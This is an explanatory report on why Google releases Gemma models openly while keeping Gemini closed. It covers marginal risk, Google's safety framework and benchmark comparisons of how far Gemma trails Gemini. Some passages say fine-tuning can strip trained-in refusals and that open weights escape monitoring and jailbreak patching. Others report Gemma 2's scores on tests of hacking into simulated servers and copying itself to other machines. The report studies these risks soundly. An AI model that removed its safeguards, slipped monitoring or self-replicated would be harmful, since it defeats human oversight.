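# Google's case for releasing Gemma openly while keeping it behind Gemini

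## Gemma, Gemini and the difference between open and closed models

Gemma is a family of AI language models from Google that anyone can download for free and run on their own computer. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first two Gemma models on 21 February 2024 and has released three more generations since. Google also makes a more capable family, Gemini, which it keeps on its own machines. People use Gemini through Google's apps, or pay to connect their own software to it. In reports, blog posts and interviews, Google has repeatedly given two reasons for treating the families differently. It says that Gemma is weaker than the best closed models, and that systems at least as capable as Gemma are already available.

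### What a download contains

In practice, a language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, and training software adjusts them over trillions of words of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. To answer a question, a computer converts the question into numbers, combines those with the weights and converts the result back into text. Everything the model learned in training is stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of them and a program to run them can use the model without the company that made it.

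According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters and takes up 64 gigabytes, or about 19 when compressed by storing each number less precisely. The smallest model, compressed for phones, needs 0.8 gigabytes. According to Google's *Gemma 4* launch post, the 64-gigabyte version fits on a single data-centre chip and the compressed versions run on consumer graphics cards.

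An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so people can use the model only through the developer's own service. Google calls Gemma models "open models" rather than "open source". Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), posted the day Gemma was first released, explains that the weights are free to download, but the terms vary by model and may not amount to an open-source licence. Developers who used the first Gemma had to agree to avoid harmful uses, but Gemma 4 comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no such condition. The change probably matters less for safety than it sounds, because nothing in the downloaded weights enforced the earlier condition.

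The important difference is who can see how people use the model. Every question to Gemini passes through Google's computers, where Google can block it, or notice a pattern across many questions and suspend the account. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, includes safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and the patching of "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model out of its refusals) among the possible safeguards. Only the safety training is part of a downloaded model, so the other safeguards don't apply to someone running Gemma on an offline laptop. Google acknowledged this gap in its 2024 post, writing that many AI safety tools assume restricted access and extra controls such as query filters.

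A person with the weights can also change the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on new examples until it behaves differently. Owners of closed models sometimes sell customisation too, but they decide which changes to allow. Gemma's users need no one's permission, and much of what they do is useful. The research institute INSAIT built a Bulgarian-first language model on Gemma, and Yale University worked with Google on a version that helps look for new cancer therapies. By April 2026 Google counted more than 100,000 variants. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, and Google writes in its framework that releasing weights may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

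The last difference is that Google can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the interface through which outside software uses Gemini, lists many withdrawals. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. On 18 September it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, and in October it began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to a successor. Google can also delay a closed model's public release. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Google made Argon generally available 13 days later. Google has no such controls over Gemma once it has released the weights, and it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and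 Lacombe, 2026) announced in August that Gemma had passed one billion downloads.

### Two families from one laboratory

Gemma models are separate from Gemini and smaller, so downloading Gemma does not give anyone Gemini itself. Google trains them using much of what it has learned from building Gemini. The Gemma Team's *Gemma* (2024) describes architectures, data and training recipes "inspired by the Gemini model family". The models also use Gemini's vocabulary, the list of roughly 256,000 word fragments into which a model splits text.

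Later generations of Gemma were more closely tied to Gemini. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes training the smaller models by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger "teacher". The small model learns to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next word, which provides more information per word of text than ordinary training on the word that actually came next. A year later the team trained every Gemma 3 model this way, and its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the family as designed jointly with Gemini. Google says it built Gemma 4 from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, whose first model had reached developers in preview four and a half months earlier.

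| Generation | First release | Sizes, in parameters | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2 and 7 billion | 7 billion |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 9 and 27 billion; a 2-billion model followed on 31 July | 27 billion |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 27 billion |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | four models from 2.3 to 31 billion; a 12-billion model followed on 3 June | 31 billion |

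The Gemma 2 dates come from TechTarget. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presents the late addition to Gemma 4 as a model for laptops. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page still showed Gemma 4 as the newest main generation, alongside specialised variants for tasks such as translation and reading medical images.

The size of the largest Gemma model has hardly changed since mid-2024, but the family's top score on one hard science test doubled between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, from 42% to 84%. "Small" therefore describes the hardware a model needs and is a poor guide to what the model can do. Outsiders also cannot compare Gemma and Gemini by size, because the leaderboard in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* leaves the parameter counts of the Gemini models blank.

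Researchers call the most capable models that exist at a given date "the frontier". Google's own frontier is the most capable Gemini model it has released by that date. Since 13 October 2026, that has been Gemini 4 Argon, which Google calls "our most capable model".

### Dangerous capabilities and added risk

Google first issued the Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and version 3.1 dates from April 2026. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. To set a level, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to a disaster and works out the minimum abilities it would need. Some levels concern misuse for cyber attacks, large-scale manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others concern models that speed up or automate AI research. A model reaches the weapons level,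 for instance, when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Because models improve between Google's periodic tests, Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels. A model that crosses one may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google works out how close the model is and draws up a response plan. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. A model meets a Critical Capability Level if it can do a specified dangerous thing, regardless of what other models can do.

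Marginal risk, by contrast, is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose a town has three shops that sell bolt cutters, and thieves there steal 100 bicycles a year. A fourth shop opens, selling the same cutters, and thefts rise to 101. The new shop's marginal risk is one bicycle a year, even if thieves used its cutters for a quarter of the thefts, because most of them would otherwise have bought from a competitor. Now suppose that the three older shops write down every buyer's name, while the new one leaves its cutters in a box on the pavement. Thefts might rise by far more than one, since people who would never have given a name can now get cutters. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore has to compare the conditions of access as well as the tools. Google includes both in its framework, reasoning that if other public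 models are similarly capable and also have few safeguards, the marginal risk of a new deployment "is likely low". This criterion is relative, since the verdict on one model depends on what other models can do.

### How to tell that one model is behind another

The simplest way to compare models is to give them all the same fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers call a benchmark. GPQA Diamond, one of the most widely used, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA stands for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", and experts wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The smallest Gemma 2 model scored 24.7%, no better than random guessing.

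Benchmark scores can mislead. If the questions, or close copies, were in the training text, the model may be remembering the answers. Developers filter their data to prevent this, but the Gemma Team warns in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* that some risk always remains. Test conditions, such as how long a model is allowed to reason before it answers, also differ between companies. The team declined to compare Gemma 3 with other companies' models on standard benchmarks because testing them under Google's own settings would not guarantee a fair comparison.

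Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that ranks models by human preference. A visitor types a question and sees two answers from unnamed models. The visitor then votes for the better one. From many such votes Arena works out an Elo rating for each model, on the scale that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If D is model A's rating minus model B's, then

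expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a tie counting as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. In March 2025 the largest Gemma 3 model stood at 1338 and the largest Gemma 2 at 1220. The difference of 118 points means that voters should have preferred the newer model about 66% of the time, so even a jump of a whole generation left the older model winning one vote in three.

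Arena ratings from different dates are hard to compare. The Gemma 3 model rated 1338 in March 2025 was rated 1366 in the June 2026 table in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. The earlier figure was preliminary, but the change is larger than the margins of error of the two ratings, and the model's weights had not changed in between. Any comparison of Gemma with Gemini on Arena should use ratings from the same day.

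The two methods can also rank the same models in opposite orders. In March 2025, Gemma 3's largest model was 36 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed Google model from the year before, on Arena, which measures whose answers people prefer. On GPQA Diamond, which tests science knowledge, it was 17 percentage points below, at 42% against 59%. The lag, or time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it, therefore depends on the measure. Neither method tests directly for the abilities that the Critical Capability Levels describe. A model whose answers people prefer may be useless to someone building a weapon. High scores in graduate chemistry and biology are more worrying, but they fall well short of showing that a model could help someone carry out an attack.

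This report restates Google's two grounds for releasing Gemma as rules, which it names the trailing test and the availability test. The trailing test allows a developer to release a model openly if the model is clearly behind the developer's own frontier. The availability test allows it if people can already get access to comparable or stronger systems.

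## What Google has said in defence of releasing Gemma

Google has made its case for releasing Gemma in the safety sections of four technical reports, a launch-day blog post, comments to a US government agency, and interviews with Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. The reports and comments carry more weight because they are statements by the company, whereas a chief executive's informal remarks on a podcast don't commit it to anything. In 2024 Google mainly argued that Gemma could add little harm because larger systems were already available. By 2026 it had dropped that argument from its report and relied on its own safety tests.

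### The first release

The Gemma Team gave its fullest defence in *Gemma*, the report on the first two models. It argued that the release would let new companies and independent developers build on models they could not easily have made themselves, and would give safety researchers more models to study. It also warned that Google could not stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for harmful purposes, regardless of the terms of use, and could not filter the model's answers, which made false or toxic output more likely to reach users. The team tried to make up for the missing filters by cleaning the training data and testing the models before release.

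The Gemma team weighed all this up in two sentences. Given the larger systems that people could already use, it expected the release to have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". For that reason, and because the models were useful, it was confident that the benefit outweighed the risks. The argument depends mostly on the comparison with larger systems, without which the team would have had to estimate how much harm people might do with Gemma. "Larger systems" presumably included Gemini Ultra 1.0, which Google offered through its cloud service, so the phrase covered both of Google's grounds, that Gemma was weaker than Gemini and that people could already get something better.

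The Gemma team called the release irreversible, described the harms of open models as "not yet well defined" and acknowledged that nobody had an established way to evaluate them. It wrote that Google might explore longer testing, staggered releases or other forms of access as capabilities advanced. It did not say which capabilities would trigger these measures or how long a staggered release would last.

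In its blog post of the same day, Google added that it had held Gemma to "a higher bar" than its proprietary models when evaluating the risk of abuse or harm. The tests covered weapons-related abilities, hacking and autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Google said it set the higher bar because fewer mitigations exist for open models. This makes sense, since a company that cannot patch a product after release ought to be surer of it beforehand. But Google did not explain what the bar was or how much higher it was than Gemini's, so nobody outside the company could check whether Gemma had met it.

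### Google's advice to the US government

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecoms and information policy, asked for views on open-weight models. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), dated 27 March, is the closest Google has come in writing to a rule that open releases should lag behind closed ones. Google wrote that guidelines "could suggest" that developers who want to release the weights of their most capable models first offer them in a more controlled way, such as through an API, "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents".

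Under the suggested guideline, a developer would first offer a model through an API and later release the same model for download. Google instead keeps Gemini behind an API and has let people download Gemma from its first day. A year of API use under the guideline would produce evidence about the model the developer planned to release. When Google releases a new Gemma model, the evidence from real users concerns Gemini, which has different weights and perhaps different weaknesses. Unlike a fixed delay, the guideline also makes release depend on what happens during the wait, so a developer whose model caused a serious incident would have to reconsider releasing it.

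Other parts of the comments fit poorly with the Gemma reports. Google warned that basing a model's openness on any one attribute would miss much of the risk, which is an objection to releasing a model merely because it trails another. It also urged the agency to consider what models can do "independently from model size", although the Gemma Team's argument had pointed to "larger" systems. And Google foresaw that some models would be so dangerous, for instance because they could speed up the development of hacking tools, that the presumption should be against releasing their weights. That criterion is absolute, since it depends on what the model can do.

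Google's general theme, The Decoder reported, was that openness is a spectrum. Google made no firm proposal for where to draw the line, telling the agency that no agreed criteria existed for deciding whether to open a model and that developers should not write them alone. In the meantime, Google said it released AI systems only when the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and that Gemma had met this standard. A month earlier, the Gemma Team had written that the benefit outweighed the risks, without the word "significantly".

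### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

*Gemma 2* repeats the assessment that the effect would be negligible, but now cites only the number of "larger and more powerful open models", leaving out closed systems. This makes the argument stronger, because someone who wants to avoid monitoring gains little from Gemini but could easily download another open model.

The wording changed again in March 2025. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* referred to the number of "larger powerful open models available", dropping the earlier words "and more". This may be only copy-editing. Read literally, though, the new sentence no longer compares abilities, and it would be true even if every larger model were powerful but slightly worse than Gemma 3.

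None of the three versions of the sentence names a model, and the Gemma 2 results show why names would help. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is about two and a half times the size of the largest Gemma 2. It beat Gemma 2 by 79% to 75% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but scored 12 points lower on Arena. Whether Llama was "more powerful" depends on which test matters to the reader, and neither measures dangerous abilities.

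The team ran such tests and reported the largest Gemma 2 model's results beside those of two Gemini models. In the hacking exercises, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. In the self-copying tests, it attempted tasks such as setting up a language model on a rented server, and the team counted how many intermediate milestones it reached.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2, 27 billion |
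|---|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking exercises solved, out of 76 | 28 | 62 | 34 |
| Google's own hacking exercises solved, out of 13 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Hack the Box exercises solved, out of 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-copying milestones reached, out of 45 | 16 | 25 | 22 |

The team called Gemma 2 "unsurprisingly much less capable" than Gemini 1.5 Pro at hacking. This is better evidence of whether Gemma trails Gemini than a general benchmark would be, because it concerns abilities that could do harm. The evidence is mixed, though, because Gemma 2 scored below the newer Gemini model on every test where their scores differed but beat the older one on two of the four tests.

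The same tests support a simpler argument, that Gemma 2's dangerous abilities are so limited that it might be safe to release however it compares with Gemini. It completed none of the ten self-copying challenges from start to finish, and failed even the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. The team also judged its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards to be low, based on multiple-choice questions.

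The team also wrote that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma. This deserves little weight because Google cannot see what people do with a downloaded model, and someone misusing one is unlikely to report it to the team.

### Gemma 4 and the missing sentence

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the team published its report in July. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* states that the models undergo "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and that the team shares models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". The report omits the sentence about larger models.

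Google had described its cost-benefit standard to the US agency in almost the same words two years earlier. The earlier Gemma reports also gave a reason to think the risk was small, which was that people could get something similar elsewhere, but readers of the Gemma 4 report have to take the team's confidence largely on trust.

The team didn't explain why it dropped the comparison, which it could still have made, because seven larger open models rank above the largest Gemma 4 in its own Arena table. Perhaps the team found it awkward to argue that the release would make little difference when the rest of the report presents Gemma 4 as a rival to much larger open models. Or someone may have just rewritten the section. The omission doesn't show that Google has abandoned the availability test, which is still in its Frontier Safety Framework.

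The change from "a higher bar" to "the same" evaluations looks like a relaxation, since Google's reason for the higher bar still holds, but there are two more charitable readings. A "bar" can mean the result a model needs to pass, while "evaluations" are the tests themselves. Google could run identical tests on both families and still require a better result from Gemma, though the team did not write that it does. Gemini's testing has also changed since February 2024, when Google had not yet issued its Frontier Safety Framework, so testing Gemma the same way as Gemini in 2026 may well be stricter than the "higher" standard of 2024.

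Outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right. The Gemma 4 team published no hacking or self-copying scores like those for Gemma 2. It reported "minimal policy violations" in tests of content such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. It ran all its tests without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open model. But a low violation rate mostly measures how reliably a model refuses, and for an open release it matters more what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

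### Hassabis's year

The idea of a fixed gap comes from Hassabis. The mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him in Google DeepMind's podcast episode *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, released on 14 August 2024, which includes a segment of almost five minutes on open source. According to a listener's notes, Hassabis suggested in that segment that laboratories should maybe open only models that are about a year behind the frontier. The notes are a paraphrase, so his exact words, and how firmly he meant them, are uncertain. The listener added in brackets that DeepMind would probably take this approach and was roughly doing so with Gemma, but it is unclear whether that part came from Hassabis or from the listener.

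According to the notes, Hassabis considered openness good in almost every case, with an exception for technology that serves harmful as well as useful purposes. He thought open models were fine for the time being but would become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems were more "agentic", meaning able to carry out tasks with many steps on their own. He called open release "a one-way door".

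Two years from that episode was August 2026, so the period he was worried about has begun. Gemma has also become more agentic. On Terminal Bench Hard, where a model must complete difficult tasks by typing commands into a computer, the largest Gemma 4 scored 36%, compared with 4% for the largest Gemma 3. On Hassabis's own forecast, there is more reason to be cautious about Gemma now than when he made the remark.

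Hassabis did not always mention a gap when discussing open models. In *Demis Hassabis*, a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how Google would protect its weights from thieves. Hassabis brought up open source himself, asking how its supporters would stop criminals or hostile states from repurposing general AI systems, and said he had not heard a compelling answer. He said there had to be "some balance" but did not say what it was, and he mentioned neither Gemma nor a delay. Patel later asked about a model that could help an untrained person build a pandemic-class weapon. Hassabis replied that Google would need to fix the problem before deploying the model generally, and he did not make this conditional on what other companies' models could do.

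He raised the same question about bad actors with Axios (2025) in February 2025, a month before Gemma 3 came out, and warned that more useful agents would also be more powerful "in the wrong hands". Again, he does not mention a year-long gap in the published interview. It would have been a natural place to mention the idea if Google had adopted it as policy.

Hassabis, who had suggested the year-long gap, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu succeeded him. Both were executive sponsors of the first Gemma report, which contains the "negligible effect" assessment.

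### The argument in premises

Nobody at Google has laid the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction might go like this:

1. Google cannot take back a release of weights, so it should release them only if the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google wrote this to the US agency, and the Gemma 4 team repeated the standard.
2. Gemma has large benefits for research, for developers and for the people who use what they build. The team argued this from the first report onwards.
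3. The risk that counts is the risk a release adds to what people can already do. The team never defended this in the Gemma reports, but took it for granted when it judged the effect on the "overall" level of risk.
4. People can already use systems at least as capable as Gemma. The team made a claim of this kind in its first three reports and left it out of the fourth.
5. Gemma is well behind Gemini, so Google has had time to learn what models of Gemma's ability can do. This rests mainly on Hassabis's podcast remark, with some support from the Gemma 2 test results.
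6. Google's own tests of Gemma have found nothing dangerous enough to outweigh the benefits. Google relied on testing in its launch-day post, and the team did so again for Gemma 2 and Gemma 4.

Therefore, Google may release Gemma's weights.

The argument doesn't need all six premises. Anyone who accepts the first two only has to be convinced that the risk is small, and Google has offered three reasons to think so: similar systems are available (premises 3 and 4), Gemma trails Gemini (premise 5), and Gemma did acceptably in tests (premise 6). Any of these could be enough if well supported, and one can fail without undermining the others. For example, Gemma's test results don't depend on whether other open models are available.

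Premise 5 has the least support in Google's own writing, and its logic has a gap. If Gemini has been on sale for a year and nobody has caused a disaster with it, that is good evidence that a model of that ability is safe behind Google's controls. It is much weaker evidence that a similar model is safe when released without those controls, as Gemma is.

No document discussed here makes the lag a binding rule. The first Gemma report says only that Google "may explore" staggered releases. The comments to the US agency describe what guidelines "could suggest", and only for a developer's most capable models. Hassabis's remark was tentative. The Frontier Safety Framework does not exempt a model from its critical levels for being old or second-best. So the trailing test describes a pattern in Google's releases that Google could end at any time without breaking a written commitment.

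### Other explanations for the lag

The lag may have little to do with safety. Hassabis gave different reasons for it on 29 April 2026, in an interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). Asked about Gemma 4, he said that no laboratory has enough spare computing power to make two frontier models at maximum size. He also said that Google wanted small models for Android phones, glasses and robots, and had decided to open them because "they're vulnerable anyway once you put them out on the surfaces". He presumably meant that the owner of a phone can extract any weights stored on it, in which case Google loses little by publishing them.

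Both reasons are plausible but incomplete. A shortage of computing power explains why Google doesn't train a second, open model as large as its best Gemini, but not why it keeps Gemini's weights to itself, since publishing a finished model takes no further training. The argument about devices applies well to the smallest Gemma 4 model, which Google compressed for phones, but poorly to the largest, which is far too big for an ordinary phone. Hassabis described the decision as applying at the "nano size level", so Google must have had some other reason to open the bigger models.

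Hassabis raised one possible motive in the same interview, when he said it was important to have Western open models because Chinese ones were currently in the lead. That aim conflicts with keeping Gemma a fixed distance behind Gemini, because Google would have to keep Gemma competitive with the Chinese models however close this brought it to Gemini. If the best Chinese models were only three months behind Gemini, a Gemma model a year behind would not be much of an alternative.

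The obvious commercial explanation is that Google wants to protect its sales. If it published Gemini's weights, any cloud company could run the same model and undercut Google. None of the Google texts discussed here gives this reason, so this is an inference, though a fairly safe one. It also fits the pattern of releases, since a free model that is clearly worse than the paid one attracts developers without taking many customers away. Hassabis did say that the arrangement "works for us strategically".

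Retired models would be a useful test of these explanations. For example, Google no longer has sales of Gemini 2.0 Flash to protect, and a rule that allowed the release of anything a year behind the frontier would allow Google to publish its weights. Google could still have a commercial reason to keep them secret, because competitors might learn from them how it builds its models.

Hassabis also gave a technical explanation for the delay. According to StationLM, he said Google assumes that distillation will bring a frontier model's abilities to "really tiny" models half a year to a year later. He added that some of the same progress shows up in Gemma. He had suggested a similar gap in 2024 as a precaution, but the 2026 figure was roughly how long the engineering takes. Outsiders can find it impossible to tell the two apart while the engineering is slow. If Google gets better at distillation,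 the engineering delay will shrink, and keeping the gap as a precaution would mean holding back a model that was ready.

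## How far Gemma trails Gemini, and why the distance shrinks

When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, the largest version did about as well on hard science questions as the best Gemini model of a year earlier. Hassabis had suggested in 2024 that the gap would be a year. On other tests, and for earlier generations, it was sometimes closer to six months. Small models catch up with any particular Gemini model fairly quickly, partly because Google trains them to imitate larger ones. Gemma stays behind the newest Gemini only because Google keeps improving Gemini, so the gap also depends on how fast Gemini improves.

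### Measuring the lag

Gemma's lag in each generation is the time between the release of its largest model and the release of the first Gemini model that scored about as well on the same benchmark. The lag depends on the benchmark, so the table below uses two for each generation. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions.

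The scores come from Google, except the science score for the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is a range that two outside testers found. The Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023) has the scores for the first Gemini models, and *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), a copy of Google's summary of the model, has those for the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Gemma model | First Gemini at about the same level | Scores, Gemma v Gemini (%) | Lag |
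|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1, 7 billion (February 2024) | None: Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023) was already better | MMLU 64.3 v 71.8; MATH 24.3 v 32.6 | At least 2 months |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion (June 2024) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (December 2023) | MMLU 75.2 v 71.8; BIG-Bench Hard 74.9 v 75.0 | 6 to 7 months |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion (March 2025) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024 version for science, September 2024 version for maths) | GPQA Diamond 42.4 v 37–46; MATH 89.0 v 86.5 | 10 months for science, 6 for maths |
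| Gemma 4, 31 billion (April 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version (March 2025) | GPQA Diamond 84.3 v 84.0; Humanity's Last Exam 19.5 v 18.8 | 12 months |

The method gives only a minimum lag for the first Gemma. Gemma beat Gemini Nano 2, a 3-billion-parameter model for phones, by 64% to 56% on MMLU, but it was clearly worse than every Gemini model Google had built for data centres. It was also worse than PaLM 2, Gemini's predecessor, so the lag was longer than the two and a half months Gemini had existed.

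Gemma 2's lag of six or seven months and Gemma 4's lag of twelve are measured against different tiers of Gemini, so the increase doesn't show that Gemma is falling further behind. Gemma 2 caught up with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the middle model of its family. The top model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was still 8 points ahead of Gemma 2 on MMLU and 11 ahead on MATH. Gemma 4 caught up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the best model Google had. Measured against Ultra, Gemma 2's lag would have been longer than seven months, but these scores don't show how much longer.

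The table shows that Gemma catches up with any one Gemini model within about a year, at least on some tests, but it doesn't show whether the lag is getting shorter or longer. The same catching up happens within the Gemini family. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Gemini Team noted that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had overtaken Gemini 1.5 Pro from a year before.

### Gemma 3 and the three versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro

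*Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as "comparable to Gemini-1.5-Pro across benchmarks". Its results support this for some abilities and contradict it for others. They also cover Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper model of the same generation as 1.5 Pro.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
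| HiddenMath | Unpublished maths problems | 60.3 | 47.2 | 52.0 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 89.0 | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| Bird-SQL | Writing database queries | 54.4 | 45.6 | 54.4 |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 64.9 | 62.3 | 65.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 29.7 | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| FACTS Grounding | Sticking to a supplied document | 74.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Global MMLU-Lite | Knowledge in many languages | 75.1 | 73.7 | 80.8 |
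| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 67.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 10.0 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.4 | 51.0 | 59.1 |

Gemma 3 was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at maths, equal at database queries and nearly equal at questions about images. The lead in maths is probably real, because one of the maths tests, HiddenMath, is private to Google and its questions are unlikely to have leaked into the training data. On the other six benchmarks Gemma 3 was between 4 and 17 points behind. The gaps were widest in recalling facts and in science, as expected of a small model, which has less room to store facts from its training data. "Comparable to Gemini 1.5 Flash" would have been a fairer description, because Gemma 3 beat that model on seven of the ten tests.

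The name "Gemini 1.5 Pro" covers at least three versions, and Google improved the model a lot between them. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Models*, the February 2024 version scored 58.5% on MATH and the May version 67.7%. The Gemma Team lists 86.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it must have compared Gemma 3 with a later version. That version was almost certainly one called 002, because nearly all its scores in *Gemini 2.5*, apart from the programming score, are within a point or two of the Gemma Team's. According to Design for Online's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May ’24)*, an update replaced the May version in September 2024. In maths, then, Gemma 3 had overtaken a model about six months old.

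In science, Gemma 3 was well short of that version and roughly level with the one before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the earlier version's release date as 14 May 2024 and its GPQA Diamond score as 46%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in figures reproduced by Design for Online, measured the same version at 37%. Gemma 3's 42% lies between the two scores, which gives a lag of ten months. The nine-point gap between two tests of the same model is also a reason not to take small differences between reports seriously.

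The claim that Gemma 3 was comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro could imply a lag of six, ten or thirteen months, depending on the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. If Google adopted a rule about how far Gemma must trail Gemini, it would have to specify the version as well as the benchmark.

None of these figures covers Google's most capable models in March 2025. An experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February, was 22 points ahead of Gemma 3 on GPQA Diamond. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro (03-25) scored 84%, widening the gap to 42 points in the same month that Gemma 3 was released.

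### Gemma 4 and the Gemini of a year earlier

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the nearest match for the largest Gemma 4 model, but it also had more than one version. The table compares Gemma 4 with the first version of 2.5 Pro, the mid-2025 version that the Gemini Team described in its report, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. MRCR v2 tests whether a model can pick out the right one of eight similar passages in a long text, here up to 128,000 word fragments.

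| Benchmark | Gemma 4, 31 billion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.5 | 11.0 | 18.8 | 21.6 |
| MRCR v2 | 66.4 | 54.3 | – | 58.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 80.0 | 59.3 | – | 74.2 |

On the two knowledge tests, Gemma 4 came surprisingly close to both versions, scoring slightly above the March 2025 one and two points below the later one. Humanity's Last Exam separates models of this level much better than GPQA Diamond does. Flash scored 11% on it and Pro scored 22%, and Gemma 4 was clearly closer to Pro. The March 2025 version dates from 25 March and Gemma 4 from 2 April 2026, a gap of twelve months and eight days.

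The lag looks shorter on the other tests. Gemma 4 scored 8 points higher than the later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at finding things in long texts, and 6 points higher at programming. The programming result is weaker evidence because the Gemma Team used LiveCodeBench v6, while the Gemini Team used problems from January to May 2025. Scores on this benchmark depend on which problems are chosen, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's is 34% in one Google report and 30% in another.

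Gemma 4 also scored 85.2% on MMLU-Pro, but the Gemini 2.5 report does not include that test. The best Gemini score in the Gemma 3 report is 79.1%, for the experimental 2.0 Pro of February 2025. Gemma 4 clearly beat that score, so it was less than fourteen months behind Gemini on MMLU-Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro launched on 18 November 2025 and scored 77.0% on MRCR v2, according to the launch scores posted that day in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). Gemma 4, released four and a half months later, scored 11 points lower. On long texts, Gemma 4 therefore ranked between the Gemini of mid-2025 and the Gemini of that November, putting it about five to ten months behind.

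The distance has grown since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* compares several models on MRCR v2, and the best of them scored 97%. Gemma 4 gets about one answer in three wrong, compared with about 3 in 100 for the best model. Someone using Gemma 4 can't tell which answers are wrong, so they would have to check all of them. On GPQA Diamond, the best score on record at Epoch AI is also 97%. Gemma 4 scores 13 points lower, which means it makes about five times as many mistakes.

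*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of the first Gemini 4 model on 13 October. Argon was Google's most capable public model for only four weeks. On 28 October, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had come first on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, with 59 points to 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google at first gave Carbon only to selected cyber-security defenders. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on 10 November.

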